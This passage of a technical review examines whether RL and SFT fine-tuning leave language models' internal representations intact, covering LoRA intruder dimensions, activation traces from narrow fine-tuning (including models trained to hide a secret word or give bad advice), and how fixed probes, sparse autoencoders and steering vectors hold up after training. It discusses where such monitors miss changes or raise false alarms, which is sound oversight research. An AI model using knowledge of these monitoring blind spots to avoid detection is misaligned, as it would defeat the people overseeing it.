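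In the single-adapter set-up, the low-rank adapter can still change activations a lot along its one direction, because LoRA multiplies its learned matrices by a scaling factor, which is 256 here. Thinking Machines used a factor of 32 for its rank-one adapters.

A single adapter is useful for separating new features from old ones. As in the previous section's rank-one example, it adds $s\,(v\cdot x)\,u$ to the output of one matrix and leaves every other weight unchanged. So if the added vector makes the model give bad advice about medicine as well as money, the original model's later layers would have responded to that vector in the same way. Training found a vector that produces this behaviour without having to change how later layers respond to it.

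This looks much more like switching on an existing feature than creating one. But training could have found a direction $u$ that the original model never used on ordinary text, so this isn't quite proof. The argument is also weaker with adapters on nine layers, because the later adapters can learn to respond to the earlier ones.

This distinction matters to anyone who relies on an old steering vector or probe. If training only activates an existing feature, an old probe for that feature should detect the change, but if the misbehaviour lies along a direction that nobody has labelled, every old probe could still work correctly and miss it.

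### New singular directions after LoRA

LoRA can also leave new directions in the weight matrices. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after SFT. They call a vector $y_j$ in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the original singular vectors $x_i$:

$$\max_i\,\cos(y_j,x_i) < \epsilon,$$

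for a chosen threshold $\epsilon$. They looked mainly at the ten vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix.

In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256. The model trained on mathematics had none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on six classification tasks, showed the same contrast between low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning.

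To test whether the intruders affect the model's behaviour, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning, measured by loss on pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Scaling down an original singular vector of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders interfere with what the model learned in pretraining.

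Yet Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even though only the LoRA models had intruder dimensions. LoRA forgot more at high learning rates and when they trained one model on several tasks in a row. So intruder dimensions help explain differences between LoRA models, but finding none in a fully fine-tuned model doesn't show that it preserved more than a LoRA model did.

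A new singular vector is also a property of a matrix, and it might not correspond to any feature. It means that the layer now responds strongly to an unusual combination of inputs or writes strongly in an unusual direction. The loss changes in the scaling experiment, so later layers do react to the new vector, but the experiment does not show which concepts its direction carries or whether the old directions for truth or sentiment have moved.

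### Traces in activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as learning false facts about baking, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. The models were based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

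$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h^{\text{ft}}_j(x) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x)\big].$$

They then converted this vector into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a model's activations during a simple repetition task and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers, the vector produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the models, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

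An AI agent with access to these results, and five chances to question the models, identified in broad terms what 91% of them had been trained for. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty questions.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the vector affects the model's output. They replaced only the fine-tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's component. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose, so the models were using this direction. On ordinary text, the loss fell for a Qwen and a Llama model, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. The result on ordinary text was unclear for a Gemma model, apparently because its activations had changed so much that replacing any component did harm.

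Fine-tuning had changed these models' activations in a way that affected their predictions, even on unrelated text. Again, though, much of the change looks like an existing concept being active too often. The original Qwen model surely had some representation of cats before fine-tuning gave it a preference for them. But Minder and colleagues steered the fine-tuned models, so their steering results don't show that the originals would respond to the vector in the same way.

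Adding the same vector $\bar\delta$ to every activation doesn't change CKA, so CKA would not detect such a shift. The score of a fixed linear probe with weights $w$ would change by $w\cdot\bar\delta$ on every input, and at its old threshold the probe might flag nearly everything or nothing.

The traces depend heavily on the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Some models also learned the false facts less firmly when ordinary text was added. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to what the fine-tuning examples have in common. If every example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input.

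### Chosen edits and ordinary RL

A defender of the original argument could reply that many of these edits were chosen for their effect, whereas RL does not target a model's most fragile weight. This reply works well against the super-weight experiments. In the RL example from the previous section, with 1,280 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, no weight moves by more than 0.0013. The super weights that Subramanian and colleagues tracked had an average size of 0.2, and a weight of that size would change by at most 0.6%, compared with 8% on average in the training that destroyed OLMo-1B. Yu, Wang and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that modest increases helped slightly, so a change of 0.6% should do no harm.

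They also found that two chat models had super weights in the same places as the models they were derived from. Subramanian and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA also barely changed large weights, but this adds little evidence because they applied LoRA to the attention matrices, and most super weights are elsewhere.

The reply works less well against the adapters, because gradient descent also selects changes for their effect on the loss or reward. RL training produced Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers without anyone searching for fragile weights. Ordinary RL updates are not scattered at random either. Zhu and colleagues found that changes in five RL runs formed stripes, clustering in particular rows of the query, key and value matrices and in particular columns of the attention output matrices. Random edits of the same size are therefore a poor guide to what RL can do.

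However, the adapter results from RL show changes in performance, which are compatible with the view that sparse updates preserve internal representations. A model can get much better at mathematics while keeping all its old features.

The evidence for internal changes mostly comes from supervised training. Intruder dimensions arise under ordinary LoRA, which is widely used, so they aren't limited to contrived setups. But a full-weight RL update is probably too small to create one. To enter the top ten, a new direction at right angles to the old ones needs a singular value larger than the matrix's own tenth largest. In the random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from the previous section, the largest singular values are close to 2.6, while the RL-sized change had a total norm of only 0.18. Such a change could still mix old directions whose singular values are close together. Intruders are more likely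 in RL with LoRA, since LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines.

The activation traces also come from ordinary optimisation, where nobody selected weights for their effect. They are the strongest evidence here against assuming that fine-tuning leaves activations unchanged, but they come from training on narrow data, and it is unclear how far they extend to RL. Training only on mathematics is also narrow. However, RL gives no advantage to a habit that all of a model's answers to a prompt share, so it should push a model less than SFT does towards representing mathematics everywhere. A habit that varies between answers and helps, such as writing longer solutions, would get an advantage, and RL could turn it into a constant shift in the activations.

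## Measurements of representations before and after fine-tuning

RL usually seems to leave a model's activations close to what they were before training, and in most direct comparisons it changes them less than SFT does. But these studies define preservation differently, and in one, a fixed probe lost 15 points of accuracy over an RL run. None varied update sparsity on its own, so they can't show whether sparsity helps preserve representations.

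### Relative geometry

Shenfeld and colleagues found the clearest contrast between RL and SFT. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the training tasks, through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and versions of it fine-tuned with RL or SFT. The RL and SFT models had similar accuracy on the new task, but their representational similarity to the original model, measured by CKNNA, was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

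Under the original formula of Huh and colleagues, a score of 0.94 would mean that each paragraph kept roughly 94% of its nearest neighbours, if the similarities among neighbours are about equal. The formula printed in *RL's Razor* doesn't support that reading because it ignores lost neighbours. However, the SFT score of 0.56 suggests that the code uses the original formula. The printed formula would rarely give a score that low, because it takes the cosine between two lists of centred similarities, which are mostly positive for near neighbours. The appendix doesn't state the layer, the number of neighbours or the number of paragraphs, so the scores are hard to compare with those from other papers.

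The RL and SFT models differed in several ways. RL trained on the model's own answers, while the SFT answers in the mathematics and science tasks came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. Learning rates went up to $5\times10^{-5}$ for RL and $9\times10^{-5}$ for SFT. Both kinds of training used bfloat16, so the number format alone can't explain the gap, but rounding hides more of an update when its changes are small. The RL models therefore probably had an update that was both sparse and small, along with a small output shift, and any of these three might account for the score of 0.94.

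The updates in Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 runs were not sparse, so these runs could separate the effect of sparsity from that of other factors. A CKNNA near 0.94 for those models would have shown that RL preserved their representational geometry even when nearly every weight changed. But they report only task performance for these models, not CKNNA, so the result is about capabilities.

In *PRISM*, Runwal and colleagues found both sparse updates and nearly unchanged representational geometry after RL, so the two can occur together. But they didn't compare this with a version of the same RL run that changed most of the weights, so their results don't show that one depends on the other.

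### How far activations move

CKA and CKNNA don't change when the whole space is rotated. Tsatsos used a stricter measure, the cosine between the activations for the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. For RL-trained versions of the base models, the cosine was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about one degree. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by SFT on about 800,000 examples, it was between 0.79 and 0.96, or roughly 38 to 16 degrees.

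This is the most direct support for the second step of the argument, that activations change little, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe would work. An angle of one degree corresponds to a movement of about 2% of the activation's length, and much of that length may be the same for every prompt. If an activation has length 10 but typically differs from other prompts' activations by only 1, a movement of 0.2 is a fifth of the difference that a probe can use to distinguish prompts.

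*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared RL and SFT on the same mathematics questions, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base. SFT used answers from Qwen3-32B, either in its "thinking" mode, where it writes out long reasoning, or in its ordinary mode. RL used only the correct final answers.

They measured the movement of the average activation in a two-dimensional summary of each layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Let $m_\ell$ be the average position of the prompts along the top two directions at layer $\ell$. Their shift is then

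$$d = \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(m_\ell^{\text{new}} - m_\ell^{\text{old}}\big)\right\|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. This table sets the shifts beside the models' mean scores on four non-reasoning benchmarks, on which the base model scored 45.7:

| Training | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, ordinary mode | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |
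| SFT, thinking mode | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |

The RL model shifted least in every column. But on the non-reasoning prompts, the size of the shift does not match how much non-reasoning ability the models lost. The RL model shifted almost as far as the thinking-mode SFT model but scored 32 points higher. The ordinary-mode SFT model shifted three times as far as the thinking-mode one but kept more of its non-reasoning ability.

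Huan and colleagues' measure also misses some changes. Opposite movements cancel out, whether they occur at different layers or for different prompts within a layer, and a rotation that leaves the average in place gives a shift of zero. Conversely, adding one vector to every activation can produce a large shift without changing CKA, so a low score on this measure and a high CKNNA are separate findings.

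Huan and colleagues found that the RL model's outputs had also shifted less, as measured by KL divergence, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. The small latent shift thus accompanied a small output shift, as it probably did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. Huan and colleagues did not count changed weights. They chose to examine hidden states partly because they distrust weight-based measures, believing that large weight updates can leave outputs unchanged while subtle ones can shift activations significantly.

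Even an accurate measure of how far representations move may predict forgetting poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier hundreds of times with different methods and settings, and the distance its activations moved explained only about half of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ of 0.52 or 0.55, depending on the distance metric). The relationship also differed between RL and SFT, so the same amount of movement went with different amounts of forgetting.

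### Old probes on new models

Tsatsos tested fixed probes on eight successors of four base models. Each base model had one successor distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one instruction-tuned by the original developer. The probes detect harmful requests and were trained on prompts from XSTest, a set in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

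The safety direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the instruction-tuned ones. Even so, the AUROC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark. The size of the rotation was not clearly related to the change in AUROC.

A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but a short calculation shows why a probe can survive it. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two equal round clouds, and let $d'$ be the distance between their centres in standard deviations. A probe at an angle $\theta$ to the new safety direction still picks up a share $\cos\theta$ of that distance, so

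$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. On the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a refitted probe reached 0.930, which corresponds to $d' \approx 2.09$. Rotating the probe by 35.1 degrees would reduce this to about 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The old probe in fact scored 0.897, against 0.908 on the base model.

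The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is perpendicular to the probe's direction and so doesn't affect the score. Distillation also rotated 38 unrelated directions, including one for whether the prompt begins with "How", by amounts broadly similar to the safety direction's rotation.

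The results are worse at a fixed threshold. OR-Bench includes benign prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before, but they raised more false alarms. They therefore at least partly failed the stricter test for monitoring, which is accuracy at the old threshold.

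Tsatsos did not count changed weights, but SFT updates are usually dense, and distillation on hundreds of thousands of examples is heavy SFT. The old probes' rankings therefore probably survived changes to most of the stored weights in these models. According to Tsatsos, Shrivastava and Holtzman similarly found in *Linearly decoding refused knowledge in aligned language models* that linear probes trained on base models often transfer to their instruction-tuned versions.

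Pretraining changes the weights even more. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes used during pretraining to forecast a model's benchmark performance. A probe fitted at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The AUROC of a version that used LoRA to adjust the model's weight matrices dropped much more, from 0.67 to 0.56.

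*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) is the best direct test of a fixed probe across RL, and its result is less reassuring. It uses public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, an open model trained with GRPO to write code. Each test prompt lists pairs of words, adds some distracting text, and then gives one word from a pair and asks for the other. The probe uses the model's activation at the end of the prompt to predict which of 25 candidate words is correct.

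During RL, the accuracy of a probe fitted on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form the original probe couldn't decode. The rest of the drop may reflect lost information, since the model's own accuracy on lists of ten pairs also fell, from 59% to 51%.

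There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers, which come from a single RL run. The reported p-value of 0.0004 for the fixed probe's steady decline would require seven checkpoints, but the paper lists only five from that run besides the base model. The paper also reports that refitted probes on the same run show no detectable trend. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that the original summary of their post-training results was transcribed from a measurement log, and the underlying data is not in the paper's release.

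If the result holds up, it is a serious problem for the last step of the argument, because it would mean that a fixed probe can lose accuracy under the kind of training that is supposed to protect it. The experiment didn't measure sparsity, but RL with GRPO usually leaves many or most stored weights unchanged. The contrast with Tsatsos's probes may be due more to the task than to the training method, though. Choosing among 25 words is harder than separating harmful from harmless requests, so a small shift in the representations can cause more errors.

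A changed representation can also be easier to decode. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe refitted on the successor separated the prompts better than the original probe did on the base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a larger effect in OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. SFT changed the representation a good deal without destroying the information, and probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% before levelling off through DPO and RL.

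### Old autoencoders and changed features

Sparse autoencoders trained on base models often work on the corresponding chat models too. One way to test this is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. Tsatsos cites results from Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. For the first Gemma 2B model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

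In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that base autoencoders reconstruct base and chat activations comparably well, even though individual features fire in systematically different ways. They propose that the directions stay relevant but fine-tuning changes when each feature is active, rather than the more obvious explanation that the activations barely change. Tsatsos reports a 7% to 8% loss in reconstruction quality across pairs of models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families.

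The case study is refusal. Some features of the base model drift so that they become active on harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that these features mediate refusal. Someone who had labelled such a feature from texts that activate it in the base model might not have mentioned harmful requests, so the old label would be misleading in the chat model even if the reconstruction were good.

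Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of adding new ones. The transfer results don't fully support this. An autoencoder trained on the base model can describe activations only in terms of its own directions, so a new feature would appear partly as reconstruction error, and new features could account for some of the 7% to 8% increase in that error. The comparison also uses chat models, whose training typically mixes SFT with RL.

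Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied only RL. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints. They fitted one autoencoder to activations pooled from all the checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction throughout. This allowed them to track how features were used across checkpoints, but it doesn't test whether an autoencoder fitted before RL still works afterwards, because theirs was also fitted to the later activations.

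About ten features became much more or less active after RL. Those that became more active respond to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps, while those that became less active respond to things like the objects and units in a problem. The overlap between the sets of active features before and after RL (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) fell gradually from 1 to 0.716, which Du and colleagues describe as 28% turnover. If the overlap is an average over prompts, each with 32 active features, about 27 of the 32 stayed the same.

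The changes were largest near the output. In the 28-layer model, the biggest change in any feature's average activity was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. It's unclear whether these changes are small, because another comparison at layer 27, using a different autoencoder, gives a change of 0.47 for a single feature. The main autoencoder also leaves about 52% of the variance in activations unexplained, even for the original model, so it would miss any drift in that part.

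Concentrated changes like these also occur outside RL. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that SFT on a set of mathematics problems mainly shifted a small subset of autoencoder features in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Finding that only a few features changed is therefore not enough to show that sparse or on-policy updates have a distinctive effect.

### Causal role

Du and colleagues also tested whether the features that RL amplified affect behaviour. They added the directions of those features to the original model's activations at layer 27 and measured how often the model put its answer in the required tags, how often it reached the right answer in any format, and how often it did both.

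| Model | Required tags | Right answer, any format | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.2% | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| Original, steered | 60.0% | 33.3% | 19.2% |
| After RL | 53.3% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

Steering the original model reproduced the effect of this short RL run, which mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. The 95% intervals for the last column are wide, 13.1% to 27.1% after steering and 11.7% to 25.3% after RL. The result is good evidence that the directions already had this effect before RL. But layer 27 is at or next to the end of the network, so there was very little later computation for RL to change.

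Features involved in arithmetic behaved differently. Removing a small set of them from the RL model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, so the model was using them. The original model has the same feature directions, but a static intervention that forced these features to be active in it recovered only about 6 points of a 34-point gain from RL. According to Du and colleagues, the RL model keeps these features active as it works through a problem, while in the original model they fade. A steering vector made before fine-tuning could fail in a similar way even if a probe for the same feature still works.

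The original argument depends on vectors fitted before RL still working afterwards, but steering a base model with directions taken from RL tests transfer in the opposite direction. The closest evidence is in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, which transfers vectors between a base model and its instruction-tuned relative. Those models differ by a mixture of training methods, so the transfers are weak evidence about RL in particular.

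Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the causal role of whole attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after training on science questions. Their method runs the model on a question and on an altered version, for example with a different molecule. It then learns a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head and mixes the two outputs:

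$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}.$$

Training pushes the model towards the altered question's answer while penalising the sum of the $m_h$. Ideally, this leaves only the heads that matter, which form the "circuit".

The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's total. The RL model's circuit contained about 68% of these heads, and the SFT model's contained about 52%. In the runs that reached high scores on the new task, the SFT figure fell to 59.0% over two epochs, while the RL figure dipped to 69.8% and then rose to 72.5%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this to mean that RL preserves the mechanisms behind the model's earlier abilities.

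Circuits this large overlap a lot by chance. The SFT circuit contained 46.0% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original circuit. For the RL circuit, the chance level is 51.4%. The SFT overlap of 52% is therefore only about 6 points above chance, and the RL overlap of 68% is only about 17 points above. RL still exceeds chance by more, but an SFT overlap so close to chance means either that SFT reorganised the circuit almost completely or that the search is noisy. Running the search twice on the same model could distinguish these explanations.

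Another limitation is that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found the circuit using chemistry questions, which resemble the training task, so its preservation is at best indirect evidence about common sense or instruction following. The comparison of training methods is also hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about where RL training started. According to the methods section, the RL model was trained from the SFT model, which would mean that RL partly restored a circuit that SFT had disrupted. In the chart of training progress, however, both start from the original model.

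In this study, the RL model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the SFT model did, but its circuit overlapped more with the original's. This differs from the usual pattern, seen in the experiments of Huan and colleagues, where smaller output shifts accompanied smaller changes inside the model.

### Sorting the results, and the missing comparison

Sorted by what each result tests, the evidence looks like this:

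| Sense of preservation | After RL | After SFT or mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for the same prompt | Cosine of at least 0.9998 (Tsatsos) | Cosine of 0.79 to 0.96 (Tsatsos) |
| Relative geometry | CKNNA 0.94 (Shenfeld and colleagues); CKA near 1 (Runwal and colleagues) | CKNNA 0.56 (Shenfeld and colleagues) |
| Fixed probe | Accuracy down 15.0 points (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | AUROC nearly unchanged, more false alarms (Tsatsos) |
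| Refitted probe | Accuracy down 7.2 points (Ravulapalli and Chadha) | AUROC slightly up (Tsatsos) |
| Use of features | About ten changed substantially (Du and colleagues) | Features fire in new patterns (Galichin and colleagues) |
| Causal role | 68% of circuit heads shared (Rojas Nunez and colleagues) | 52% of circuit heads shared (Rojas Nunez and colleagues) |

RL seems to preserve the geometry of representations better than SFT and to move them less, and it probably preserves circuits better too. SFT appears to do better on fixed probes, although the two probe results come from different models and tasks. The shift measured by Huan and colleagues doesn't fit any of these categories because it tracks only the average position of the prompts' representations.

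Only Shenfeld et al. and Runwal et al. both report on update sparsity and measure representations. Neither group compares the representations from a sparse RL run with those from a dense one.

Shenfeld and colleagues' float32 and bfloat16 models would be the most informative pair to test. Their updates should be similar in size and differ mainly in how many changes survived rounding, whereas RL and SFT models differ in almost everything. The SGD and AdamW versions of Qwen3-8B in *Do We Need Adam?* are another candidate, but their updates probably differ in size as well as sparsity. For either pair, one could compute CKNNA on ordinary text and test a few probes and steering vectors fitted on the original model, keeping their thresholds and strengths unchanged.

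## Output shift as a rival explanation

If sparse updates don't protect what a model has learned, a small change in its outputs might. This could mean that models whose outputs shift less lose fewer capabilities, or that their internal representations stay intact. Shenfeld and colleagues have good evidence for the claim about capabilities, at least in a toy setting, but much less for the claim about representations. One of their measurements counts against the simplest version of the claim about representations.

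### KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to other software). They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can. They used many settings for both RL and SFT, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Both methods improved performance on the new tasks, but SFT lowered scores on the other tasks, while RL left them almost unchanged.

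They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x))\big].$$

They call this the forward KL. It is large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the original often gave.

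Most of the evidence comes from ParityMNIST, a toy task small enough for hundreds of training runs. A three-layer network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 6 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many different output distributions are therefore equally good, just as many different texts can solve the same mathematics problem. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

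RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT version labelled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, while another randomly labelled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 saved networks. Forgetting plotted against forward KL followed a single curve for RL and both SFT versions, and a quadratic fit gave $R^2=0.96$.

In the language models, the same kind of fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates, noting that the errors around the curve average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so a zero average doesn't show that the unexplained variation is noise.

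### Training on the closest correct answers

A correlation this strong could still come from some other difference between RL and SFT. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the always-correct label distribution closest to the original network's outputs for each ParityMNIST image. SFT on labels drawn from these distributions, which they call "oracle SFT", caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on data generated by an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting to within noise.

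So RL isn't necessary for good retention. SFT can do as well or better if its training answers are close to the model's existing outputs. However, Shenfeld and colleagues report both tests only for the toy network. Changing the labels also changes more than KL. The network had first been trained on labels drawn evenly from all digits of the right parity, so the oracle's labels mostly matched what it had already learned. That probably made the gradients and weight changes smaller, as well as the output shift.

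### Other predictors of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared forward KL with other measures of change on the toy task, again with quadratic fits:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL (original model first) | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL (fine-tuned model first) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
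| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 distance | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Sparsity or rank of the update | Not applicable |

The direction of the KL divergence matters little, since 0.93 is nearly as good as 0.96. Both directions fit much better than the measures of weights and activations. The paper reports no such comparison for language models, where forward KL fits less well.

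The paper gives no value for sparsity or rank, presumably because neither varied and so neither could explain why some models forget more than others. The float32 updates weren't sparse, and every method produced full-rank updates.

The Fisher-weighted distance predicts forgetting surprisingly poorly. When updates are small, the squared distance weighted by the full Fisher matrix on the old task's inputs is about twice the KL divergence on that task, which should track forgetting closely. Perhaps the updates were too large for the approximation to hold, or the calculation used only the diagonal of the matrix and lost too much information.

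The activation result is the most relevant to representations. As noted earlier, forgetting has the same relationship to forward KL in RL and SFT, but its relationship to activation change differs between them. So an RL network and an SFT network with the same KL will have forgotten about equally, but their activations will generally have moved by different amounts. We therefore can't use the output shift alone to infer how far the activations moved.

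This also means that forgetting and activation drift aren't reliable measures of each other, since a model may change considerably inside and still pass its old tests, or lose some skills while its activations barely move. The result isn't evidence of damaged features, though, because L1 and L2 distances also include changes from rotations and rescalings that lose no information.

### Why RL tends to stay close to the original model

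The theory in *RL's Razor* starts from rejection sampling, which keeps only a model's correct answers. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, $S$ the set of correct answers, and $p(S)$ the chance of a correct one. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot|S)\big) - \ln p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p(\cdot|S)$, which is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. So the always-correct distribution closest to the model keeps the model's relative probabilities among correct answers and gives incorrect answers zero probability.

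Shenfeld and colleagues then describe RL with a success-or-failure reward as repeating two steps. The first is rejection sampling, which gives the always-correct distribution $q$ closest to the current model. The second fits the model to $q$ by picking the $\pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi)$ from the set $\Pi$ of distributions the model can represent. Under certain assumptions, the process converges to the always-correct model in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$.

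The theorem makes strong assumptions: there are finitely many answers, the model forms an exponential family, and each fit is exact or has errors that add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not in general form such a family. The theorem also requires every model in $\Pi$ to give every answer nonzero probability, and at least one of them to always be correct. These two requirements conflict unless every possible answer is correct, so the result makes sense only as a limit that training approaches.

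Ordinary RL also takes small gradient steps and never completes the fit. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.40, correct answer B with 0.10, and a wrong answer with 0.50, and has one adjustable score per answer. A policy-gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so A gains more than B. The third row of this table shows the result of taking very small steps until accuracy reaches 99%. The last row shows the result of SFT on data that consists almost entirely of B.

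| Model | A | B | Wrong | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Closest with 99% accuracy | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 1.61 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 1.72 |
| SFT towards B | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 3.20 |

RL ends up much closer to the original model than this SFT model does, but it doesn't find the closest solution. It raises the model's preference for A from 4:1 to about 30:1. The theorem doesn't apply here because the errors shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. RL's failure to find the closest solution fits the toy experiment, where oracle SFT did better than RL. The oracle would have had no advantage if RL had found that solution.

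*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which analyses a method in which a model acts as its own teacher, splits the forward KL in a way that makes such comparisons clearer. If the original model is right with probability $z$ and the new one with probability $\alpha$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi) = z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha} + z\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^+\|\pi^+) + (1-z)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0^-\|\pi^-),$$

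where the superscripts restrict each model to its right or wrong answers. The first two terms are the unavoidable cost of the new accuracy, 1.61 in the example. The other two measure how far the model has rearranged its preferences within each group, which adds 0.11 for RL and 1.59 for SFT. A fair comparison of output shift therefore needs models of similar accuracy. *Denser ≠ Better* takes the link between KL and forgetting as an assumption, so it isn't a replication of that link.

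Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, explain RL's advantage differently. They use a simulation in which the ideal output distribution has one hump for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the model starts with two humps, an RL-like objective moves one to the new task and largely leaves the other alone, whereas under an SFT-like objective the model loses 0.12 of its overlap with the old hump. If the model starts with a single hump, RL does slightly worse, with a loss of 0.70 against 0.64 for SFT. The model also begins to forget under RL when the new task is far from anything it already does.

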